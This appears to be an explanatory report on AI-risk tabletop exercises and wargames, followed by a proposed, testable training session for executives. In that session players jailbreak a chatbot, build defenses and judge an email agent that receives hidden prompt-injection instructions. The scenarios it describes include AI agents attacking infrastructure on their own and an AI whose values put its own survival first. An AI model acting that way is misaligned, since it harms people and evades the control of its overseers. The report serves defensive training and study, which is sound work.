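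The players also never decide whether the power plant should exist. With AI, whether to have the system at all is often the first question a board faces. *Threats & Trade-offs* comes a little closer because money spent on security can't be spent on finding customers, but its players can't cancel the product either.

Defenses in these games have no drawbacks except their cost. Firewalls never block genuine customers, and monitoring never reduces the plant's electricity output. A chatbot's safeguards, by contrast, can block legitimate users, as the word filter did in the Gandalf trial. A director could therefore do well at Decisions and Disruptions and still approve so many restrictions on a chatbot that nobody would want to use it.

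## What AI tabletop exercises report about officials and experts

In an AI tabletop exercise, officials and experts mostly talk while the organizers take notes, whereas players of a security investment game can see which attacks their purchases stopped. The notes point to plausible gaps in governments' crisis plans, but they are little help in judging whether participants understood AI risk better afterwards. As of December 2026, no published exercise with officials seems to have asked them for risk estimates both before and after play.

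### Two turns with FlowGPT

RAND, an American research organization, has used this kind of exercise for decades. In *"The Day After..." Study*, Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) gave teams scenarios in which someone had used nuclear weapons and asked them to work out a policy response. Shamir and colleagues used RAND's "Day After" method for their FlowGPT exercises, which RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

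In the first turn, the officials had to respond to cyberattacks carried out with FlowGPT. Their fictional government had publicly backed and funded its developer, so acting against the company would mean admitting their own failure and damaging a national asset. They also had to decide whether the attacks were a national crisis or a routine problem for the cyber agencies. They had no baseline assessment of how exposed the country's infrastructure was, so they couldn't tell which systems to protect first.

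In the second turn, the officials had to deal with the rival model, which they couldn't recall because anyone could download it. Proposals for protecting critical systems ranged from restricting access to the AI model to simulating attacks on those systems. The officials also had to decide whether to keep threat intelligence within a small group of trusted allies or share it widely, even with possible adversaries.

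Afterwards, participants wanted agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis and their own experts to evaluate AI models. They thought specific advice to the organizations most at risk would be more useful than a general warning or silence. Public funding and government contracts could also give them leverage to get more information from developers.

These practical suggestions come from people who might have to manage such a crisis. But the published summary doesn't mention any survey, before or after the exercise, of how likely the officials thought such a crisis was.

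### A cyberattack with no known attacker

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes more fully how a "Day After" session runs. Its scenario, Robot Insurgency, takes two hours and requires no preparation. Ten to 16 people play the US president's most senior security officials, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called them together.

1. An expert briefs the players on a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. It has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and there are similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible.
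2. The players ask questions, discuss options from their fictional staff and recommend a response to the president.
3. The story jumps forward a week. A second briefing reveals that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. They have spread worldwide and are taking control of factories, and nobody knows what they want.
4. The players recommend a new response and then reconsider their first one. In some sessions they also discuss what the government could have done beforehand.

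The players' biggest difficulty was not knowing who had launched the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If it was an AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. They could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its cooperation. Some measures made sense either way, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised.

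RAND ran this scenario four times in 2025 with 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 people in the fourth session had government experience, compared with one of the 12 in the third. So when Smith and colleagues report what "participants" wanted, they may mean mostly analysts.

The findings come from notetakers' records, which RAND analysts searched for disputed issues, missing capabilities and missing plans. This is a reasonable way to find gaps in a government's preparations, but it doesn't measure what players learned.

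### Forty-three races

The largest published set of observations comes from Intelligence Rising, the board game about a race between governments and AI companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on almost 200 hours of play, at about four and a half hours per game. Their account mixes what the facilitators saw, what they inferred about players, and conclusions about the real world.

The facilitators saw players behave in ways that would be worrying in real leaders. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop advanced AI jointly, the facilitator often asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. In almost every game, the facilitator gave the team that was about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay for safety reasons. No team took it, although many players knew about AI safety and had argued for it earlier in the game.

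But players had other reasons to go ahead. Each team had conditions for winning, and the designers describe the game as implicitly zero-sum. A dice roll then decided whether the AI was safe. A player who gambles late in an afternoon game risks only a disappointing ending, so the result is weak evidence of what the head of a real AI company would do.

The facilitators also inferred that play can change players' beliefs a great deal. They report that many players arrived with some confidence about how AI would develop and came to appreciate how uncertain it was. Players also seemed to become more humble about planning and to take cybersecurity more seriously. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say these are facilitators' impressions from talking to players during and right after games. They did not measure players' beliefs before and after play, but they plan a separate study based on surveys and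 interviews.

They observed that players mostly worried about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms early in a game, and about catastrophe later. But AI in the game becomes more powerful every turn, so a player who talks about catastrophe in the last turn may be responding to the game without having changed their view of real AI.

The paper documents the facilitators' own change of mind better than anyone else's. Over the years, they became more worried about a race causing a war. They also became more accepting of China winning the race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. One reason was that players acting as China tended to put safety first. But the players were mostly from Europe and the United States, and the facilitators question how accurately such players portray other countries. The games may show only how Westerners with an interest in AI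 safety behave when playing China.

The sample also contains few obvious decision makers. In 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. The groups that booked games included AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses. The paper's list of these groups has no separate category for governments.

### Do players change their minds?

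Older research on wargames gives some idea of what players learn and remember. Barringer and Whaley (1965), in *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience*, contacted the 148 people, many of them officials, who had played in the university's nine crisis games since 1958. Of the 82 who replied, 57 (69.5%) said they had learned something. Among the 25 interviewed in person, about three-quarters could still describe the crisis they had played or the purpose of the game, some of them up to six years later.

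Barringer and Whaley concluded that the game "sensitized" players more than it taught them. It made them more aware of things they already knew, and what they took from it depended on the knowledge and concerns they brought. If the same is true of AI exercises, ministers may leave more worried about whatever worried them when they arrived, such as China or rogue AI. The study relied on players' own reports, and the center that ran the games also ran the survey. But its staff had more reason to exaggerate the learning than to play it down, which makes their modest conclusion more believable.

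Waddington, Thomas and colleagues ran a stronger test in *Education from inside the bunker*, randomly assigning 141 college students to play Defcon, a video game about nuclear war, or to read an article. The two groups' attitudes to nuclear weapons changed differently on three of the questions they answered before and after. Attitudes changed more among women and people who seldom played video games.

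This is some evidence that play can affect attitudes in ways reading does not. However, the players were students, and Defcon has no facilitator or group discussion. The researchers also point out that attitudes can change without careful thought.

Enjoyment is an even weaker sign of learning. Rosen and Kerr (2024) found in *Wargaming Preferences* that students at the US Naval War College wanted more wargames after playing one.

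An organizer could ask players for risk estimates at the start and end of an exercise. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026) reports on a survey that asked national security professionals similar questions, including about the probability of losing control of AI. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the American think tank that ran the survey, the 111 participants included current and former officials and military officers.

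### An hour of talk at Harvard

Even if officials' estimates rose after an exercise, the role-play might not be the reason. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a rise after an event with no role-play. In March 2026, about 180 people came to Harvard to hear Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then asked him questions and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

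Before and after the exercise, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. They had to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference, so their estimates don't cover what will happen if governments act. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people, whose median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

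The rise in the median estimate from 50% to 70% makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and each median figure is the midpoint of the range containing the median answer. With ranges this wide, a few people moving up can shift the median by 20 points. The mean, also calculated from midpoints, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 (61%) chose the same range both times.

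People who already knew the subject moved less:

| How much they had heard about the risk | People | Raised their estimate | No change | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The apparent fall in concern among experts is based on only two people. The rise among newcomers is better supported, and it matters for executive workshops because many executives would also be newcomers. After an hour, newcomers' confidence in their estimates had also risen the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, but nobody can yet check whether their new estimates were more accurate.

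The study has no comparison group, so some of the rise might have come from people answering the same question twice or feeling that a higher number was expected. Attendees had also chosen to come to a talk about extinction, and Soares, the speaker, co-authored the study. But a before-and-after survey at a tabletop exercise would have much the same problems. If players' estimates rose by six points after an exercise, the Harvard result would be a good reason to ask whether a talk could have done the same.

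Many exercises include a talk as well as a game. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, players first discussed the institute's research on AI risks and then faced a possible loss of control at an AI lab. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* describes an exercise for public safety officials that began with presentations on how AI was likely to improve. Surveying players only before the briefing and after the game would not separate the briefing's effect from the game's.

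### What a quiz would miss

Organizers of these exercises can reasonably reply that changing individual beliefs was never the main purpose. *Rehearsing the Future* argues that real crises often go wrong because people don't know what others will do and so coordinate poorly. Governments, companies and researchers usually work separately and have little practice at making decisions together quickly.

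A quiz can't easily find this sort of problem, because each person may answer correctly. Suppose a ministry's cyber chief knows that a serious AI incident should go to the Cabinet, and the Cabinet secretary knows that the cyber agency handles AI incidents. Both would pass a test on their own procedures, but neither knows when an incident becomes serious, and they discover this only when they have to act together. The officials in the FlowGPT exercises had a similar problem.

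In Smith and colleagues' Robot Insurgency, players may all have known that it matters who launched an attack, but they didn't see that the best measures against one attacker would ruin the response to another until they had to choose a response. Afterward, they wanted faster ways to trace an attack and a list of measures that would help regardless of who was behind it.

These discoveries are most believable when players describe institutions they know. If an official says their agency has no plan for shutting down infected robots, a colleague can check the claim the next day. A think tank analyst who forgets to call an ally while playing the defense secretary reveals much less about the government.

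An exercise could therefore be worth running even if no player's estimate of AI risk changed. For example, a two-hour game is worthwhile if it leads a country to agree on a crisis threshold. But this benefit to planning doesn't show that the players would be better at deciding which AI systems to approve.

### Who decides what goes wrong

The scenario's author decides what goes wrong, so players can't learn from the exercise how likely that failure is. Smith and colleagues chose to emphasize loss of control because it could do so much harm, though they say it is unclear how it might happen. Choosing a scenario for its severity makes sense when planning for emergencies, but a player who takes the choice as a forecast will overestimate the risk.

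The organizers of a tabletop exercise choose the emergency, as do the organizers of a fire drill. People don't leave a fire drill thinking that office fires are common, because they have spent years in offices that didn't burn down. Few officials have comparable experience with advanced AI, so the exercise's script may influence how likely they think its scenario is.

The designers of Intelligence Rising set the rules so that AI progressed faster than their own median estimates. They wanted players to conclude that progress might be faster than the players had expected. The designers now think the faster pace was surprisingly accurate, so the lesson may have been a good one, but players would have received it even if the designers had been wrong.

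The game's designers also had companies race ahead unless governments act early, and governments fell behind in most games. This shows that players often failed to act early enough under those rules, but it can't show that the rules are realistic. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) nevertheless reported that the project "validates" alarm about reckless competition. Players' behavior gives that alarm some support, but the 43 games don't confirm it independently because they all share the same built-in assumption.

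Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes an exercise that was more open about its assumptions. About a dozen people played out the forecast in the report *AI 2027*, in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and AI improved at the forecast's pace whether or not the players found it plausible. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values, which put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. Adler presents the exercise as a way to explore what could happen if AI develops that fast. Players can learn about those consequences without learning whether the forecast is right.

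The script also influences what players ask for. After Robot Insurgency, they wanted ways to shut down robots and vehicles and to analyze AI agents quickly. After RAND's Viral Uplift scenario, described in another *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), the proposals included better biological surveillance and early warning. Both lists may be sensible, but neither exercise shows which to fund if there is money for only one.

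Players do not always accept a scenario's premises. About a fifth of Barringer and Whaley's respondents complained that it was hard to accept a scenario set several years ahead, and players tended to fall back on their own assumptions about the present. Players of Intelligence Rising often resisted the idea that one company could become rich enough to control the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss this resistance under common misconceptions, but they allow that the players may have been judging the market realistically. A facilitator who dismisses such doubts as a failure of imagination could miss useful expert judgment.

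Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes an exercise that the US cybersecurity agency held at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. The agency did not publish the scenario, perhaps for good security reasons, so outsiders cannot judge its assumptions or tell which problems the players discovered and which ones the agency had written for them.

Even a published scenario needs outside evidence before anyone uses it to set priorities. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* is based on a full-day exercise that the Canadian think tank held in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and Cabinet. The report calls its findings preliminary but recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, partly because they are becoming more plausible. A day of role-play can reveal how badly a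 government would cope with those scenarios, but evidence that they are becoming more plausible has to come from elsewhere, such as tests of real AI systems or incident records.

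## How to design and test a session for executives

### What the law now asks

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act used to require companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a weaker duty. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate or use AI systems on their behalf, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the European Commission had proposed dropping companies' duty altogether, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping it in this softer form.

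Article 4 may not cover every board member. A non-executive director who votes on a chatbot but never uses or runs one doesn't clearly fit its wording.

The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022) is a cybersecurity law for organizations in sectors such as energy and health care. Member states must require members of these organizations' management bodies, including boards, to take training so that they can identify risks and assess how the organization manages them. The directive is not about AI, but an AI assistant that can read customer records is a cybersecurity risk.

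Each country writes the directive into its own law. German law requires managers to train "regularly" but sets no length or interval, according to *Schulung für Geschäftsleitungen* (2026), guidance from the federal cybersecurity agency, BSI. The agency recommends a thorough first session and regular follow-ups, for instance when the management or the company's risks change. It suggests formats such as tabletop exercises and a kind of red-teaming in which one team plays the managers and the other the attackers. It regards live hacking demonstrations as an extra. The agency considers training on protective measures alone insufficient, because managers must also learn to assess risks and their effects on the business.

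A jailbreak game by itself would therefore fall well short of the German duty. Even a good two-hour session on AI would cover only part of it, since managers also have to know about things like backups and suppliers. The rules may soon change. The Commission proposed amendments to NIS2 in January 2026 (ISC2, 2026), and the law firm Reed Smith expects the final text in early 2027.

Neither EU law requires companies to prove that their training improved anyone's judgment. An organizer who wants to know whether it did has to build a test into the session.

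### A two-hour plan

Nobody has tested a complete session like the one below with executives. Evidence supports some of its steps, and others are inferences from research on different people or tasks. The plan suits about eight participants and a facilitator who understands prompt injection.

| Minutes | Step | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Estimate how often eight AI systems fail | Inferred from quiz experiments on confident errors |
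| 10–30 | Attack a chatbot | Interviews with players, but no trial |
| 30–40 | Compare one's own result with those of many attackers | Inferred from experiments with gambles |
| 40–60 | Defend the chatbot | Inferred from the records of Tensor Trust |
| 60–80 | Work with an agent that has access to data | One experiment on warnings, in which every task contained an attack |
| 80–105 | Debrief | Many studies, mostly of how well people do a task |
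| 105–120 | Decide a new case | None; the step tests transfer |
| Three months later | Estimate again, for new systems | None; the step tests what lasts |

### Estimates before play

Each participant reads eight short descriptions of AI systems and privately writes down how likely an attacker is to break each one. The question has to define the attacker and what counts as a break, because an answer to "How secure is this system?" can't be checked. A checkable question is "How likely is one attacker to get a customer's address out of this system in an attack campaign of up to 50 attempts?"

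The organizer needs to attack the systems beforehand to learn their true failure rates. AI models can do most of this work. A hundred campaigns against each of eight systems would take at most 40,000 attempts. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, produced 22,500 attacks with a model small enough to run on a single graphics card. If 30 out of 100 campaigns succeed, the true rate probably lies between about 21% and 40%, which is precise enough to distinguish a system with a 30% failure rate from one with a 5% or 90% rate. The measured rate applies only to the kind of attacker used in the test, though, and a skilled person might succeed more often.

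About half the systems should be hard to break. If they were all weak, the most pessimistic participant would look like the best judge.

Writing the estimates down gives participants a specific error to correct, although the evidence that this helps comes from quizzes. The estimates are also the baseline for any later test, and an organizer who forgets to collect them can't recover them afterwards.

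### What the players are told to look for

Players then attack a chatbot for 20 minutes. No study has established the best length, but 20 minutes should be long enough for players to feel the surprise that players of *Cracking Aegis* described, and it leaves most of the session for other activities.

The wording of the task may affect what participants find. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from one line to more than five hundred words. The researchers then took five real sets of instructions for people and had a model rewrite them to vary which harms they named and how precisely. An AI attacker used each of the 45 resulting versions to attack five models.

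Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not, so examples made the same models look about 50% more vulnerable. Attacks were less successful when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%). Naming a precise target sometimes made attacks much less successful. Against one well-guarded model, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions asked for physical harm in general, compared with 5.3% when they asked for steps to make the poison ricin.

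The results for examples and definitions are weaker than they look because Feffer and colleagues did not add or remove these features. Some of the five original texts had them and others didn't, so something else about those texts could explain the difference.

All the attackers were also AI models, so any effect on executives is an inference. The effect of examples is more likely to carry over than the effect of harm definitions. People imitate examples too, and a director who has just read about the forgetful grandmother will probably try something similar. But Feffer and colleagues suspect that definitions of harm lowered the success rate by triggering the models' safety refusals, which directors don't have.

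An organizer could start with a broad task, such as making the assistant do something the company would regret, and show a worked example only after ten minutes. Counting the successes before and after the example would show the players how much the hint helped. The facilitator should also say what the task left out. Feffer and colleagues point out that an exercise can't certify that a model is free of harms the players weren't asked to look for. For example, a board that spends 20 minutes hunting for a password doesn't learn whether the same model gives biased advice on hiring.

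### Everyone else's attacks

Next, players see their own results beside those of many other attackers. For example, a director whose 20 attempts all failed might see that nearly every attacker who made 500 attempts got in.

Players who beat the chatbot should also see how it performs against other attackers, and how a better-protected chatbot performs against the same attacks. Otherwise they may assume that defenses are typically this easy to beat.

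Fox and Hadar's work on small samples is the main reason to expect this step to help. Nobody has tested the step with a jailbreak game, although it would be one of the easiest to test.

### Defending the chatbot, then trusting an agent

The players now get 20 minutes to protect the chatbot they attacked. They can rewrite its instructions, add a filter or combine safeguards. Software then sends each new defense 20 recorded attacks and 20 ordinary customer requests, and players see how many of each it blocked.

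The recorded attacks should include the player's own best one, since new defenses in Tensor Trust often failed to stop the attack that had prompted them. In a final round, an AI attacker could see the new defense and adapt to it, which would show players that a defense can pass a fixed test and still fail. Players could also compare a single safeguard with a layered defense, which let far fewer players through in the Gandalf trial.

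So far the players have dealt only with a chatbot that keeps a secret. The next system should look more like something a board would approve, such as an assistant that reads incoming email, searches a customer database and sends replies. All the data should be fake, and the assistant should have no connection to the company's systems.

Participants do four short tasks with the assistant. In two of them, an incoming email contains hidden instructions. The other two are clean; Li and colleagues' HAT-Lab experiment had no clean tasks. After each task, participants say whether they would accept the assistant's work. Two clean tasks are too few to measure one participant's ability, but results from many sessions would show whether people were rejecting good work as well as bad.

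The facilitator goes through the attacks immediately afterward, because many people who missed attacks in HAT-Lab ended up trusting AI more. Participants then decide which of the assistant's powers to remove. For example, they could limit it to drafting replies for an employee to send, or to opening only the record of the customer who wrote. This follows David C's advice to limit the damage an attack can do.

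### Twenty-five minutes of debriefing

Debriefing has more research behind it than anything else in the plan. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Tannenbaum and Cerasoli pooled 46 samples, most from simulations and over half from medicine. The average debrief lasted about 18 minutes. Performance was 0.67 standard deviations higher with debriefs than without, or 0.54 excluding three unusually large results.

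The paper's main result, a 25% improvement, is easy to misread because its percentages match positions on the bell curve. An average performer would rise from the 50th to about the 75th percentile, which could mean doing the task a little or a lot better. Many of the studies did not assign people at random, so some of the difference may have other causes.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) pooled 61 studies and found a slightly larger effect of 0.79. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies, lists performance, attitudes, knowledge and teamwork among the outcomes that improved. The session would use debriefing to improve executives' estimates of how often an AI system fails. Debriefing has not been tested for that purpose, which is very different from improving teamwork in a simulated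 emergency.

The research is less clear about who should lead the discussion. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found an effect of 0.75 with a facilitator and 0.25 without one, but the second figure comes from only two samples. According to the QIC-WD summary, Keiser and Arthur found that teams working on team performance did better when they led the discussion themselves, while individuals working on their own performance did better with an expert. Executives attend as a group, but the session aims to improve each person's judgment, so an expert facilitator seems the safer choice.

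A facilitator doesn't guarantee that people learn more. The review *Exploring in-person self-led debriefings for groups of learners in simulation-based education* includes a 2018 study of 57 nursing students by Kim and De Gagne. Students debriefed by a facilitator showed better practical skills than those who debriefed themselves, but neither group's knowledge or self-confidence changed significantly.

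Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted a session as a debrief only if participants worked out lessons for themselves from specific events. Being told by a coach how to improve did not qualify. A facilitator who spends the 25 minutes explaining prompt injection is giving a lecture, and the research on debriefing is not evidence that a lecture works.

The usual questions fit the session well:

- What did you expect to happen? The written estimates answer this, so nobody can claim to have known all along.
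- What did happen? The chat logs and pooled results answer this. The QIC-WD summary says that objective records make debriefs more effective.
- What went well, and why? Players explain step by step why an attack or a defense worked.
- What could go better, and how? Each person names one thing to ask about the next AI proposal at work.

An attacker may get the assistant to draft an email full of customer data that fails to arrive because the address is misspelled. Based on Tinsley and colleagues' findings, the facilitator should describe this near miss as a leak that almost happened rather than one that was avoided.

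Good questions may also make a game more satisfying without changing what players think. Platz and Juettler (2025), in *Development of basic-needs experience and finance-related attitude through game-based learning*, studied 293 German school students who played a board game about money. Some groups answered specific questions, such as whether a strategy from the game would work with their own finances, while others reflected more generally. Specific questions and more strategic choices made students feel more capable, independent and connected to others during play, but the researchers found no difference between the groups in how attitudes to financial planning developed.

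### A case the players haven't seen

In the last 15 minutes, each participant reads a proposal for a different kind of system and decides alone whether to approve it. It might be an assistant that reads suppliers' invoices and prepares payments. The vendor says in its brochure that its filter "stops" prompt injection.

The organizer should hand out two versions of the case at random. In one, the assistant can send payments by itself. In the other, it can only prepare them, and an employee checks the supplier's bank details against an independent record. Both versions have the same brochure and filter. If participants have learned to look at what a system can do, they should approve the second version more often than the first. If they have only become more alarmed, they will reject both.

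Each person also writes down one condition for approval and one question for the vendor. The group discusses the case only after everyone has answered, because the chair's opinion might otherwise sway the others.

About three months later, participants estimate the failure rates of eight new systems in a ten-minute follow-up that can be done online. Muñoz et al. (2022) suggest that trainers who use debriefs may need to do more to help people keep their skills over the long term. Any new caution may fade too, as it did among the young drivers after a crash.

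### Scoring the estimates

The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability that a defense fails, and o is 1 if it fails and 0 if it holds. Lower scores are better. Suppose a defense fails in 30% of attack campaigns. These are the scores for four forecasts:

| Forecast | Score if the defense fails | Score if it holds | Expected score |
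|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

A director who says 30% does better than a complacent one who says 5% or an alarmed one who says 90%. The complacent director also does slightly worse than someone who just guesses 50%.

If q is the true failure rate, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term is 0.21 in this example, and even a perfect forecaster can't avoid it, because no one knows in advance which campaigns will succeed. The second term is the forecaster's error. An organizer who has measured the failure rates can score this error directly, which removes the luck of any single campaign.

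People's average score can improve without their getting better at telling weak systems from strong ones. Suppose four systems fail in 5%, 30%, 60% and 95% of campaigns, and a director estimates 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. The director's mean squared error is 0.066. If a frightening session adds 20 percentage points to every estimate, the error falls to 0.056, although the gaps between the estimates are unchanged. Researchers should therefore also report whether the gap between people's estimates for weak and strong systems grew.

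The score penalizes an estimate that is 20 points too low as much as one that is 20 points too high. A hospital board may care much more about estimates that are too low. If so, it can require a lower failure rate before approving a system, rather than distort its estimate.

### A trial against a briefing

Researchers could test whether play itself helps by randomly assigning executives to the session or to a briefing of the same length. The briefing group would watch recordings of the same attacks, see the same pooled results, discuss the same questions and decide the same case. If only the players saw the pooled results, any advantage they had could come from seeing those results rather than from playing.

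Everyone would estimate failure rates before the session and three months later. Half of each group would start with one set of systems and half with the other, so that an easier second set wouldn't be mistaken for learning. Researchers should announce their main measure in advance. The best choice is probably each person's error on the new systems after three months, with the gap between weak and strong systems as a second measure. Surveys of concern and self-efficacy would show whether people came away more worried or more confident without judging any more accurately.

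The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect researchers want to detect. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. By that standard, detecting a medium effect of 0.5 standard deviations takes about 64 people per group, and detecting a smaller effect of 0.3 takes about 175. The smaller effect is the more realistic target because a good briefing should teach people something too.

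Several practical details change these numbers. For the medium effect, each of them by itself would have roughly this result:

| Detail | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| None | 64 |
| A quarter of participants skip the follow-up | 86 |
| Eight people share each session, and their results are slightly alike (a correlation of 0.1) | 109 |
| Researchers adjust for first estimates that have a correlation of 0.6 with later ones | 41 |

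All three together give about 93 per group. The correlations are guesses, and a pilot with a few sessions would provide better ones.

### Finding enough executives

Executives are busy, and a single company has only a few. The 208 games that Shreeve and colleagues analyzed included 65 board-level players over 16 months. At that rate, finding 128 executives for the medium effect would take more than two and a half years, and finding 350 for the smaller one would take more than seven.

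Executives who agree to take part may be unusually interested in AI. Some will be unhappy to get the briefing when a colleague gets the game. A chief executive might hand the follow-up questionnaire to an assistant, which would spoil the most important measurement.

Fear of embarrassment could be a bigger obstacle. A director may not want a record showing that they gave a leaky system only a 5% chance of failing, especially if shareholders or a regulator could ask for it later. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli note that people become defensive and share less when they think an assessment could be used against them. Researchers should not share individual scores with employers, and should tell participants this before they start. The German guidance asks companies to document the dates and contents of training but doesn't mention individual scores.

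NIS2 could make recruitment easier, because companies it covers are legally required to train their managers. Both the session and the briefing could count toward that training if they covered the right topics. Researchers could also collect the later estimates at follow-up training.

### What a smaller study could still show

An organizer with 20 executives can't run the full trial but could compare their estimates before and after the session. This comparison has a good chance of detecting a change of about two-thirds of a standard deviation in their scores. It couldn't show that play caused the change, because any other two-hour session on AI risk might have had the same effect. But it could reveal a serious problem, such as estimates for strong and weak systems rising by the same amount.

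Randomizing a single step would be more informative and take almost no extra work. All 20 executives could make a second set of estimates halfway through the session, with a randomly chosen half seeing the pooled results just before and the rest just after. Everyone would still get the full session. One group of 20 is too small to be conclusive, but several organizers could use the same systems and questions and combine their results.

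Another option is a waiting list, in which half the executives take the session now and the rest take it three months later. Everyone gets the session, which should help with recruitment. This design compares the session with no training, so it can show whether the session as a whole works, but not whether it works better than a briefing.

Researchers could also run the full trial with middle managers, who are much easier to find. If the session clearly failed with them, that would be a good reason not to take up directors' time with it. A success would be encouraging but not conclusive, since directors are usually older, see less of the technical detail and make decisions as a group. A smaller study of real boards could then check whether their estimates and decisions changed in the same direction.
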